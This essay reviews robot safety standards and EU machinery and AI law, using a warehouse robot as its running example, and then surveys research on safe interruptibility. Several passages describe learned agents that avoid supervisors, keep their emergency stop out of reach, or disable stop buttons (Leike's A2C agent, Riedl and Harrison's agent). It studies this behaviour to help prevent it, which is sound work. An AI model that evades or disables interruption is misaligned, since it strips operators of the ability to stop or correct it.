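The general method leaves many details to type-C standards, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks. In the United States, R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots in three parts. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reported in September on the last part, which deals with the responsibilities of companies that use the robots every day.

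The table of contents of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), part 1 of the industrial robot standard, includes many safety functions and mandatory methods for measuring stopping time and distance, but no clause on autonomous decisions. This omission is understandable because the standard was written mainly for robot arms in workplaces closed to the public.

Two other documents were still drafts in June 2026. One is the revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which extends the standard from personal care robots to commercial service robots, such as those that clean airports or deliver food. ISO listed it as a final draft in the approval phase, and Gao and colleagues still cited the 2014 edition in October.

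The other draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines that need active control to stay upright and may fall over when they lose power. It was at ISO's committee stage in June, and *ARC* (2026), a September paper on compliance for autonomous robots, also cites it as a committee draft. Prather and Keller (2025) explain in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that it is needed because most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when standing still.

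Publishers sell the full standards and usually give away only the scope, the definitions and the contents list. The contents list shows that a clause exists, but not how demanding it is. A requirement marked "not confirmed" in the table may well appear in the full text.

| Standard | Scope | Safety functions | Prescribed tests | Autonomous decisions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
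| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots | Person detection, braking, speed control, emergency stop | Person detection with test pieces in the truck's path | Not in the scope statement; clauses not confirmed | 2023 edition in force |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots: the robot (part 1), its integration (part 2), its use (part 3) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | All parts published, part 3 in 2026 |
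| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots (part 1) and their applications (part 2) | Part 1: emergency and protective stops, restart interlock, monitoring of speed and standstill, limits on stopping time and distance | Part 1: stopping time and distance; maximum force for robots in Class I | No clause of that name in part 1; part 2 not confirmed | 2025 editions in force |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots up to 20 km/h; not toys, medical or industrial robots | Stopping, limits on operating space, speed and force control, sensing of surroundings, stability | Verification and validation required; methods not confirmed | Own clause on incorrect decisions and actions | In force |
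| ISO 13482, revision | Service robots for personal and commercial use | As in 2014, plus restart interlocks and moving the robot in an emergency | Verification under most hazards; example method for braking distance | Own clause, with a part on verification | Final draft in June; no sign of publication since |
| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Published |
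| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Committee draft in June; still cited as one in September |

ISO is also developing ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a standard for requirements common to service and industrial robots. It was still a working draft in June, and it excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers.

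### Wrong decisions in ISO 13482

ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), comes closest to dealing with the policy. It requires the manufacturer, when listing hazards, to give particular consideration to the "uncertainty of autonomous decisions made by the robot and possible hazards from wrong decisions". The same list includes normal but unexpected movement, which could describe a learned detour quite well.

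A separate clause, 5.12, covers "hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". ISO publishes the clause's title for free but sells the text. The 2019 guide, however, explains how the hazard clauses work. Each clause lists measures in the usual order of priority, starting with safer design. A manufacturer may choose other measures if they are appropriate. After applying the measures it chooses, it has to estimate the remaining risk and show that this risk is acceptable.

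Suppose someone asks a household robot for a drink and it picks up a bottle of bleach. The manufacturer could exclude hazardous objects from the robot's use, as the guide's example does. It could make the robot read a code on each bottle and refuse any bottle without one. It could also tell users to keep cleaning products out of reach. These measures limit either the robot's choices or the damage a bad choice can do, and none requires anyone to know why the robot chose the bleach.

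Under the guide, the manufacturer is fully responsible for the robot's autonomous actions. The robot cannot be responsible, and neither is a user who operates it as intended. The manufacturer therefore has to judge carefully which decisions the robot can make alone without an unacceptable risk of harm. The guide's reason for this arrangement is that autonomy in personal care robots was "still considerably low" and often limited to simple decisions. ISO expected autonomy to grow and thought the clause would probably expand in later editions.

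The 2024 draft of the revision shows little sign of that expansion. In the 2014 edition, the clause starts on page 33 and the next one on page 34. The corresponding clause in the draft is also about a page long, starting on page 34 with the next on page 35. That leaves little room for a method of examining learned behaviour, although a page can hold a strict requirement and the committee may have changed the text since.

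It is also unclear whether the detour round the supervisor would count as an incorrect decision. The bottle of bleach is plainly a mistake, because the user asked for something else. On the detour, the robot still delivers the bins, breaks no rule and may earn more reward than on the direct route. A manufacturer could read "incorrect" to include anything that raises the risk to people, which would cover the detour because an emergency stop that nobody can reach raises that risk. A manufacturer who took the word to mean only errors of recognition or planning would probably never consider the detour. The broader reading better fits the standard's purpose, which is to reduce harm.

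The clause does not apply directly to the warehouse robot. The ISO guide classes warehouse mobile robots as robots used in industrial environments, and the same machine would fall under ISO 13482 only if it did a different job, such as fetching things in a home. The 2014 standard notes that its safety principles can be useful for robots outside its scope, so a manufacturer of warehouse robots may still use the clause. The manufacturer also has a general duty under ISO 12100 to look for every hazard.

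### What the certificate leaves to the policy

A certificate for the scanner stop supports the claim that when a person enters the protective field of a robot used within its limits, the robot will cut drive power and stop within the stated time and distance. It also supports the claim that the components that do this will fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. The file may contain similar claims about how well other narrowly defined functions work, such as the speed limit, the emergency stop and protection against unexpected restarts.

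Within those bounds, the policy can choose to take the long way round the supervisor, skirt the edge of the protective field or park the robot with its emergency stop button against a wall. The scanner, the controller and the brakes work as specified in all three cases, so all three are consistent with the statement about the scanner stop. The parked robot might still fail an assessment if the assessor checked whether people could always reach the button.

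The certificate also has to cover the learned policy if the manufacturer counts the policy's steering round people as a protective measure. ISO's guide allows obstacle avoidance to serve as a safety function in a personal care robot, and the policy would then need a performance level. That level is hard to demonstrate because a network's mistakes depend on the situations it encounters, whereas engineers can measure a relay's failure rate on a test bench. Manufacturers therefore have a strong practical reason to leave the policy outside the safety chain and let a conventional scanner stop the robot.

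A policy outside the chain is also easier to replace. The ISO guide calls for a new risk assessment when someone alters a robot's software beyond the limits the manufacturer specified, and gives the example of using a non-medical robot for a medical task. A retrained warehouse policy would normally do the same job on the same floor, at the same speeds and with the same loads. On a plain reading of the guide, that update stays within the limits, so the robot could learn a new behavior without anyone having to reassess it.

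## What the rules say about behaviour a machine has learned

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, has requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term it uses for learned behaviour but does not define. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* moved the regulation's starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guidance page from Germany's statutory accident insurers, there is no transitional phase in which manufacturers can choose between the regulation and the old directive. Robots already on the market under the directive can stay there.

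Annex III of the regulation lists the essential health and safety requirements, which bind manufacturers directly. Standards are voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows one that the EU has officially referenced, authorities presume that its machine meets the requirements that the standard covers. The numbered recitals at the front explain the regulation's purpose and help with interpretation, but they create no duties.

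### Updates and intended evolution

Under ISO's guide to personal care robots, a manufacturer could plausibly retrain a robot's policy without a new risk assessment. But under recital 32 of the Machinery Regulation, the original risk assessment should already cover the software updates that the manufacturer foresees. A manufacturer that plans to retrain its policy every month should therefore consider, before the first sale, what later versions might learn.

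An unplanned change, such as retraining by a warehouse operator, requires a new conformity assessment only if it is a *substantial modification*. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and it must also make further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong enough. Retraining that led the robot to avoid its supervisor might well increase the risk, but the obvious remedy would be to retrain it again, which is neither kind of protection.

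Annex III also requires the risk assessment to include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale "as an intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour. A manufacturer could argue that this excludes a robot learning to avoid its supervisor, because nobody intends that. However, "intended" may describe the learning rather than everything that results from it. Recital 32 supports this reading, because it covers risks that arise "due to an intended evolution". If a manufacturer intends its robots to keep learning from delivery records, an unwanted detour learned from those records is such a risk.

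The hazard would still have to be foreseeable. A manufacturer would find it hard to deny entirely that it was, since in 2017 Leike and colleagues described a simulated agent that disables its own stop tile.

The word "intended" causes no difficulty for a policy that the developer trained and fixed before sale, because the manufacturer already has an ordinary duty to identify the hazards a machine may generate, whether or not anyone intended them.

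### Misuse by people

Like ISO 12100, Annex III requires the manufacturer to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which it limits to misuse that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A learned detour is not misuse in this sense, because no person is using the machine wrongly.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines misuse more broadly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows that the definition also includes misuse resulting from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. That could cover a fleet-management program that sends the robot somewhere it was never meant to go, but it would not cover behaviour that the robot's own policy has learned.

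Foreseeable misuse includes what workers predictably do to the robot, such as grabbing its arm or pressing its emergency stop to get past. The manufacturer has to design for these actions, so it must consider how the robot responds to them. Tests for such misuse catch defensive behaviour fairly well, because an engineer who grabs the arm will feel it pull back. These tests may never provoke evasive behaviour, which starts before anyone has touched the robot.

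### Staying within bounds and stopping

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III deals with control systems. Three of its duties apply only to machines with self-evolving behaviour.

The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". The robot on its detour is still delivering bins, in aisles where it may drive, so it complies. A manufacturer could define the space more tightly, for instance by fixing the routes, but the regulation does not require this.

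It must also be possible "at all times to correct" the machine to maintain its inherent safety. The detour does not prevent this if the manufacturer can send every robot a new policy by radio. A robot that has learned to put off maintenance is harder to correct if a technician has to plug in a cable. In both cases, somebody first has to notice that the robot needs correcting.

The remaining duty is to enable the recording of safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. It applies only to software-based systems that perform safety functions. A robot's choice of aisle therefore need not be explained in the record, though the record might show why the robot stopped for a person there.

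Other clauses apply to every machine, whether or not it has learned anything. One is that the machine must not "be prevented from stopping if the stop command has already been given". A policy that kept the wheels turning after someone pressed the button would violate this, although a separate safety controller should make that impossible. The clause does not apply to the detour, because nobody has given a stop command at that point. A neighbouring clause, which does not depend on a command, requires that "automatic or manual stopping of the moving parts" be unimpeded. A robot that parks with its button against a wall arguably impedes manual stopping. It is less clear whether the detour does, because the supervisor can still walk after the robot.

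The clause most relevant to learning covers changes to settings or rules that the machine itself generates, including during its learning phase. Designers must prevent such changes if they could lead to hazardous situations, regardless of intent. If a robot updated its own network on the warehouse floor and learned to keep its stop button out of reach, the manufacturer would struggle to show that it had complied. The simplest way to comply is to stop robots from learning after sale, but this does not address habits they learned in the developer's simulator.

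Section 1.2.4.3 seems to offer the best protection against evasive behaviour, but it does not cover a mobile robot's driving. It requires emergency stop controls to be "quickly accessible", and a button on a robot that keeps four metres away from people hardly meets that requirement. However, section 3.3.3 excludes the travelling function of mobile machinery from the whole of section 1.2.4, so the requirement applies only to other functions, such as those of a robot's arm or lifting gear. For a driverless truck, the emergency stop requirement comes from ISO 3691-4.

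Annex III deals better with defensive behaviour. Section 1.2.5 makes the selected control mode override all others except the emergency stop, so a policy that kept resisting an operator's joystick commands would break the rule. A hand on the robot's arm is not a stop command unless designers have programmed the robot to treat it as one. But if the arm pushes back and hurts someone, section 1.3.7 applies. Designers must prevent contact with moving parts that could lead to accidents, whatever the reason for the movement.

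### The remote supervisor

Section 3.2.4 applies to autonomous mobile machinery, which travels and works without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a *supervisory function* that lets a person monitor it remotely. The only commands this person can give are to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position.

This removes much of the incentive for the detour, since the robot gains little by staying away from the supervisor if she can stop it from a screen wherever it goes. But the incentive could shift to areas the cameras do not cover. The regulation allows the remote controls to work only while she can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, for example by camera. If the cameras have blind spots, runs through them will include fewer remote stops, and retraining on records from the warehouse could favour those runs.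 The regulation also requires that the robot be unable to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. This would solve the problem if losing the picture made the function inactive, but the regulation leaves unclear whether it does.

The supervisor must also receive an alert about unforeseen or dangerous situations that require her to intervene. Somebody has to decide what triggers an alert, and they are unlikely to include a robot running half a minute late on a permitted route.

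A clause on ergonomics might do more to expose the habit. It requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". A robot can easily signal its next turn with a lamp, but explaining the turn is harder because a small steering network doesn't record a reason for it. Designers could add software that estimates a reason, but the estimate might be wrong.

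### The general duty to prevent hazardous situations

A broader reading of Annex III does not depend on these details. Section 1.2.1 opens by requiring manufacturers to design control systems that prevent hazardous situations. The general principles require them to eliminate hazards or minimise all relevant risks, and section 3.3.2 requires the movement of autonomous machinery to take account of the risks in its working area. These duties apply whatever the cause of the hazard, so the manufacturer has to deal with a learned habit that puts the emergency stop out of reach or takes the robot through crowded aisles.

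A manufacturer could reply that the requirements are limited in two ways. They apply only when the hazard exists under conditions the manufacturer foresees or in foreseeable abnormal situations. And if the state of the art does not allow the manufacturer to meet an objective, it only has to come as close as possible.

The broader reading is still the better one. The regulation exists to protect people, and it would be strange to hold a manufacturer responsible for a dangerous route that an engineer programmed but not for the same route when a policy learned it. But a general duty gives an assessor nothing specific to test, so it will probably matter most after an accident, when the authorities already know about the habit.

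### Whether a frozen network is self-evolving

Most trained networks have fixed parameters by the time a customer buys the machine. It is unclear whether their behaviour is "self-evolving", because the European Union did not define the term.

On the narrow reading, a system evolves only if it keeps learning after delivery, which fits the ordinary meaning of the word. *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023), an industry position paper, recommended limiting the AI Act's product rules to products with "evolving behaviour". This would have narrowed the rules only if some AI products do not evolve.

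Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading, under which a network counts if it learned its behaviour at any time, and expressly includes reinforcement learning systems that developers freeze after training. Intertek sells testing and AI assurance services, so it would benefit if more products needed them.

The recitals partly support both readings. Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense, so it meets only half of the description. Recital 54 gives the reasons for treating the covered systems strictly: they depend on data, and they are opaque, autonomous and connected. A frozen network is just as opaque and depends just as much on its training data. The broad reading therefore fits the purpose better, although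 a court could prefer the plainer meaning.

Fleet updates make it even harder to distinguish robots that learn in use from those that don't. A manufacturer may freeze each version of a policy while training the next one on records from robots at work, so the fleet's behaviour changes from month to month even though no single robot learns anything.

Whether a frozen policy counts as self-evolving matters even if the policy has no safety function, because the duties to stay within the task and movement space and to remain correctable apply only to self-evolving control systems. If the term is read narrowly to exclude frozen policies, a manufacturer could freeze the policy and no longer have to meet these duties, even though the robot would behave exactly as before.

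The European Commission's guide to the regulation may eventually help. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy on CE marking, the Commission has released draft chapters that explain Annex III, but the drafts may still change.

### When an outside assessor must look

The narrow and broad readings also affect who checks the machine. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), Part A of Annex I lists six categories of product that a third party must assess. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two are safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives asked for these two categories to be postponed.

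A camera system that has learned to recognise people and stops the robot for them falls into this group, at least on the broad reading. The warehouse policy falls outside it on either reading because its job is to deliver bins. According to Recital 54, the group gets special treatment because of the harm that could follow if a learned system responsible for protecting people went wrong. Focusing scarce assessors on these protective systems is sensible, provided the systems can cope with whatever the rest of the machine does.

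One robot can also contain both kinds of learned software. If a warehouse robot has a learned person detector and a learned steering policy, the third-party assessment requirement for the built-in detector applies "in respect only of those systems" that ensure safety functions. The assessor must examine the detector, but this category does not require them to examine the policy that determines how often the robot meets people.

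### The July 2026 amendment of the AI Act

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would also have applied to AI in machinery, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, leaves such requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, including the one that determines which systems are high-risk.

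KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes the change as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, saw the move as a chance to cut bureaucracy, but during the negotiations it complained about complicated new provisions and preferred the original rules to a halfway solution.

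The Commission must write the missing requirements and add them to Annex III, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until the EU has machinery standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may rely on the standards it references under the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, concludes that the effect will depend on exactly what the Commission writes.

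Human oversight is the most relevant item for learned self-protection. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Copying this requirement would add little to the stopping rules in Annex III, but the Commission could go further and require manufacturers to show that learned behaviour does not make the stop harder to use.

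Even then, the new requirements would cover the warehouse policy only if it were high-risk. An AI component of a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine requires third-party assessment. Under the amended act, a component performs a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or property, and according to recital 7 the provider determines that purpose. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation do not qualify, and a manufacturer would probably describe a policy that chooses routes for bins as one of these.

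An exception covers any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The manufacturer can answer that the scanner would stop the robot if the policy failed, and that the detour is not a malfunction because the policy is doing what training rewarded. The scanner argument is persuasive for a collision straight ahead but weaker for a habit that keeps people away from the emergency stop. The policy will probably escape classification unless the robot relies on it to avoid people.

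### Technical guidance on AI and functional safety

Standards bodies have also written about AI, mostly about its use in safety functions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence among its software techniques for correcting faults, and advises against it at SIL 2 and above. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice. This advice discourages learned software inside a safety function but does not apply to a policy outside one. IEC was still working on a new edition in 2025.

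ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report from 2021, explains how to consider machine learning in an ISO 12100 risk assessment. It covers machines whose learned software is designed to act within specified limits. It excludes safety systems that use AI, as well as machines designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects. The warehouse policy fits this scope if the manufacturer has set limits on speed, area and load. The detour stays within all of these limits, so checking them would not reveal it.

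ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), has a more useful scheme. It sorts AI by how close it is to a safety function, in four main usage levels:

- **Level A:** the AI is part of the safety-related system while the machine runs.
- **Level B:** engineers use the AI only to develop the safety-related system.
- **Level C:** the AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
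- **Level D:** the AI is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because designers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour well enough.

The report subdivides levels A and B by whether the AI can make decisions automatically, and it also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify other methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known.

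A manufacturer would probably want to classify its navigation policy as level D, because a separate controller handles the scanner stop, which the policy cannot override. Level C is more accurate, because the policy still affects how often the robot relies on the scanner and whether a person can reach the emergency stop. To justify level D, the manufacturer would also have to control the policy's behaviour, for example with enforced speed limits at corners and fixed routes that keep the robot within reach of staff.

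The class depends on the application as well as the network. A small policy that uses a few distance readings to control a robot on a level floor with enforced speed limits could reasonably be Class II, because engineers can test it across much of the range of conditions it will encounter. A large vision-language-action policy in a public building is closer to Class III.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but contains no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would add requirements, further guidance and worked examples. The committee was still drafting it in 2025.

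## When training gives a robot a reason to avoid being stopped

Suppose the warehouse robot can reach the packing stations through two corridors. Corridor A is short, and a delivery through it earns 10 points. A supervisor there stops the robot on 20% of runs, and a stopped run earns nothing. Corridor B is longer, so a delivery earns only 9 points, but nobody stops the robot there.

If the training algorithm counts every run, it values A at $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$ and B at 9. The robot learns to use B and appears to be avoiding the supervisor. It would do the same whenever the supervisor stopped more than 10% of its runs in A. If the algorithm instead valued A as though no stops had occurred, A would be worth 10 and the robot would learn to use it. The incentive therefore comes entirely from how training counts the stopped runs.

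Deleting the stopped runs from the training data removes the robot's incentive to avoid the supervisor, but it can also remove the only evidence that a route is dangerous. The deletion works in corridor A because her stops there have nothing to do with how the run would have gone. In a hypothetical corridor C, a delivery also earns 10 points, but a forklift blocks the way on half of the runs. Hitting it loses 20 points, and the supervisor always stops the robot in time. After the deletion, only the successful runs remain, so C looks as good as A, even though it would average −5 points per run without her.

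### Safely interruptible agents

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out the theory of this problem. They describe a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, which gives it no reward. If we ignore the step it takes to go out, the interruptions cut the average reward for working outside from 1 to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, even though its owners wanted it to carry boxes in from outside.

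Their solution starts by treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy rather than as something that happens in its surroundings. If $\pi$ is the learned policy and $h$ is everything that has happened so far, the robot chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

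Here $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the behaviour imposed during an interruption, such as standing still. $I(h)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is an upper limit on the chance that the interruption takes effect at step $t$.

A policy is *safely interruptible* if interruptions during learning don't permanently worsen what it learns. More exactly, for any choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there must be some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which the learned policy eventually does as well as the best possible policy, assuming no further interruptions for either. (A weaker version requires only that the average shortfall shrink to zero.) A robot that has settled on corridor B doesn't meet this definition, because it will always earn 1 point less per run than it could in A.

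Whether a robot meets the definition depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, one for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. After every step, they move the relevant entry towards a target made up of the reward just received and the estimated value of what comes next:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

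Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next situation $s'$, whether or not the robot takes it. This makes it an *off-policy* method, which can learn about one policy while the robot follows another. Sarsa is *on-policy* and uses the value of the action $a'$ that the robot takes next.

In corridor A, the robot soon reaches the supervisor, where driving on is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0. A stop forces it to stand still. Leaving out discounting, Q-learning values the corridor at 10 because it uses the value of the best action, driving on, even for runs in which the robot was stopped. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually took, which gives 8. The robot therefore takes corridor A under Q-learning and corridor B under Sarsa.

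Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that standard Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa with a small change: when someone interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the learned policy instead of the one imposed. They leave open whether every algorithm can be fixed so easily, and mention policy search, which adjusts a policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. This matters because developers train most walking robots with such methods.

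For Q-learning, the theorem requires that the robot's world have a finite number of situations, all reachable from one another, and that the robot try every action in every situation infinitely often. Rewards must be bounded, and the size of the updates must shrink at a suitable rate. The theorem describes where a table of values ends up in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about a neural network after a few weeks of training.

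The requirement to try everything also conflicts with safety engineering. If the supervisor stops the robot every time it reaches a certain spot, the robot gets no data on what would have happened next. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let it ignore some stop commands, a share that shrinks over time. One of their schedules sets $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$. With $c'$ at its maximum of 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps, and no manufacturer could certify an emergency stop that did that. This isn't a problem in corridor A, where the supervisor lets 80% of the runs through, but it is in corridor C, where learning the true value of C would mean sometimes letting the robot hit the forklift.

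Q-learning ignores a stop only if the training record shows the stop as an action the robot took. On a real robot, however, the policy keeps commanding motion while the safety controller holds the robot still. If the record then lists the action as "drive on" and the run earns nothing, Q-learning estimates that driving on beside the supervisor is worth only 8, and the robot goes back to using corridor B. Developers can avoid this by recording what the wheels did instead of what the policy commanded, provided that the safety controller's signal reaches the training data.

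### An on-policy and an off-policy learner at the off switch

Leike and colleagues tested the prediction in their toy warehouse with the stop tile and the button that disables it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. A halted agent stays on the tile, still losing a point per step, until the run ends, which can take up to 100 steps.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep-learning algorithms for a million steps each, repeating the training with 20 random seeds and discarding the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not, which is what Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But they first had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the tile forced on it rather than the action it proposed. The recording problem therefore also occurs in a program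 with no motors or brakes.

Off-policy learning didn't help in the absent-supervisor environment, where the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only if the supervisor is present. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when she was away. The supervisor changes the agent's score but never overrides its actions, so the updates have no imposed action to correct for.

### Uncertainty about what people want

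Off-policy learning removes a reason for a robot to avoid its off switch. The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2016, describes a robot with a positive reason to let a person control the switch. The robot is unsure whether a planned action is good for the person, but the person knows. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

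Suppose a robot estimates a 70% chance that an action is worth 10 to its operator and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting the operator decide is worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ on average, because she knows whether the action is good, which the robot does not, and blocks it only when it is bad.

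This advantage disappears if the robot is already certain, and it shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If she also blocked half of the good actions, letting her decide would be worth 3.5, and the robot would do better to act without asking. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't include this uncertainty. The warehouse policy's score for deliveries is fixed, so a stop reduces the points earned but isn't treated as evidence about what should earn them. The game is therefore a proposal for designing robots differently, and it doesn't show that robots trained in the usual way would accept being stopped.

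### Robots trained where nobody interrupts

Developers usually train walking policies in simulation with on-policy methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a relative of A2C, which used the button to avoid being interrupted. But the simulators rarely contain anyone who stops the robot, so the policy has no lost reward to learn from. It learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to be indifferent to them.

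In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) trained a Q-learning agent in a grid where it received 10 points per step for standing in one particular cell and lost 1 point per step anywhere else. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a red button that moved the agent away from its cell by remote control. The agent could walk over to the button and disable it.

When nobody pressed the button during training, the agent went straight to its cell and earned 9,967 points per trial. When the person began pressing the button after training, the agent's score fell to 5,655, but it never disabled the button because it had not experienced the loss while learning. An agent that was interrupted during training learned to make the detour and disable the button, and it earned 9,945. It learned this even though it used Q-learning, which is supposed to be safely interruptible,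 probably because the remote control was recorded as something that happened to the agent rather than as the agent's own actions.

So a simulation-trained policy may well not resist being stopped, but only because it has no experience of stops. Further training could change that. In *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments* (2021), human supervisors followed a walking robot along real pavements and took over when it came too close to people, got into danger or left the pavement without recovering. Takeovers like these change a policy only if someone trains on the records, which a developer would want to do because they come from real streets.

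### Robots trained on human interventions

Some developers have put interruptions into training deliberately. The British company Wayve did so with a small electric car, as Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning to Drive in a Day*. The reward was the car's forward speed, and an attempt ended when the safety driver took control. The algorithm's target for each action was

$$r+\gamma(1-d)\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

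where $d$ is 1 if the attempt has just ended and 0 otherwise. A takeover carries no penalty, but it sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. With Wayve's discount factor of 0.9, a car at constant speed would have expected another nine steps' worth of reward, and it loses all of that. The algorithm is off-policy, yet this gives no protection, because the takeover enters the record as the end of the attempt and not as an action somebody imposed.

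The best version learned to follow a lane along 250 metres of private road after 11 attempts and 15 minutes of driving. It had little chance to learn anything about the driver, because its only inputs were images from a forward-facing roof camera and the car's speed and steering angle. The driver was also on board for every attempt, so no route could take the car away from her. She could use an "undo" command to discard an attempt that had ended for some reason other than bad driving, such as another motorist wanting to use the road. The setup therefore kept mistakes and human interruptions fairly separate, partly by design and partly by luck.

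Even so, Kendall and colleagues recognised that a car trained this way might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in the UK. Such a car would be avoiding a situation where takeovers are common, like corridor A, rather than a mistake or a supervisor.

In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a network for a wheeled pavement robot to predict, from a camera image and a planned series of steering commands, whether the person monitoring the robot would switch off its autonomy. The robot then chose the commands with the lowest predicted chance of this. The formula for choosing commands also has a term for heading towards a destination, but the experiments set its weight to zero, so the robot's entire objective was to avoid intervention by its monitor. The data covered 17.4 km and 1,926 interventions, or about one every nine metres.

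Here the separation depends on the monitor's consistency. She was supposed to intervene for three failures: hitting an obstacle, driving into the street and driving into a driveway. If she does this the same way everywhere, predicting an intervention amounts to predicting a failure. But if two monitors take turns, one much stricter than the other, and the camera can see which one is nearby, the network could improve its predictions by recognising the person. The planner would then steer differently depending on who was there.

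*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) bases the reward on interventions alone. The robot gets −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, with no points for the task. Its return is therefore minus the discounted number of interventions. In the corridor example, A would be worth −0.2 per run and B would be worth 0. The robot would choose B however long it was, whereas with delivery points it chooses B only if the detour reduces its return by less than the stops do.

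The method works well when people intervene for good reasons. In 20 minutes that included six rounds of human interventions, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, succeeding every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. In simulation, Luo and colleagues compared interventions that usually followed poor actions with interventions at random moments. On a scale where a reference expert scores 100, a simulated hand rotating a pen averaged 78 with the first kind of intervention and 35 with the second. A simulated walker averaged 104 with the first kind and 67 with the second.

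The robot learns little from random interventions and can't avoid them, because they are equally likely whatever it does. The experiment doesn't test the case that matters most for self-protection, in which interventions depend on something the robot can influence other than the quality of its work, such as its distance from a supervisor. No off-policy correction would help in that case, because the −1 is part of the reward.

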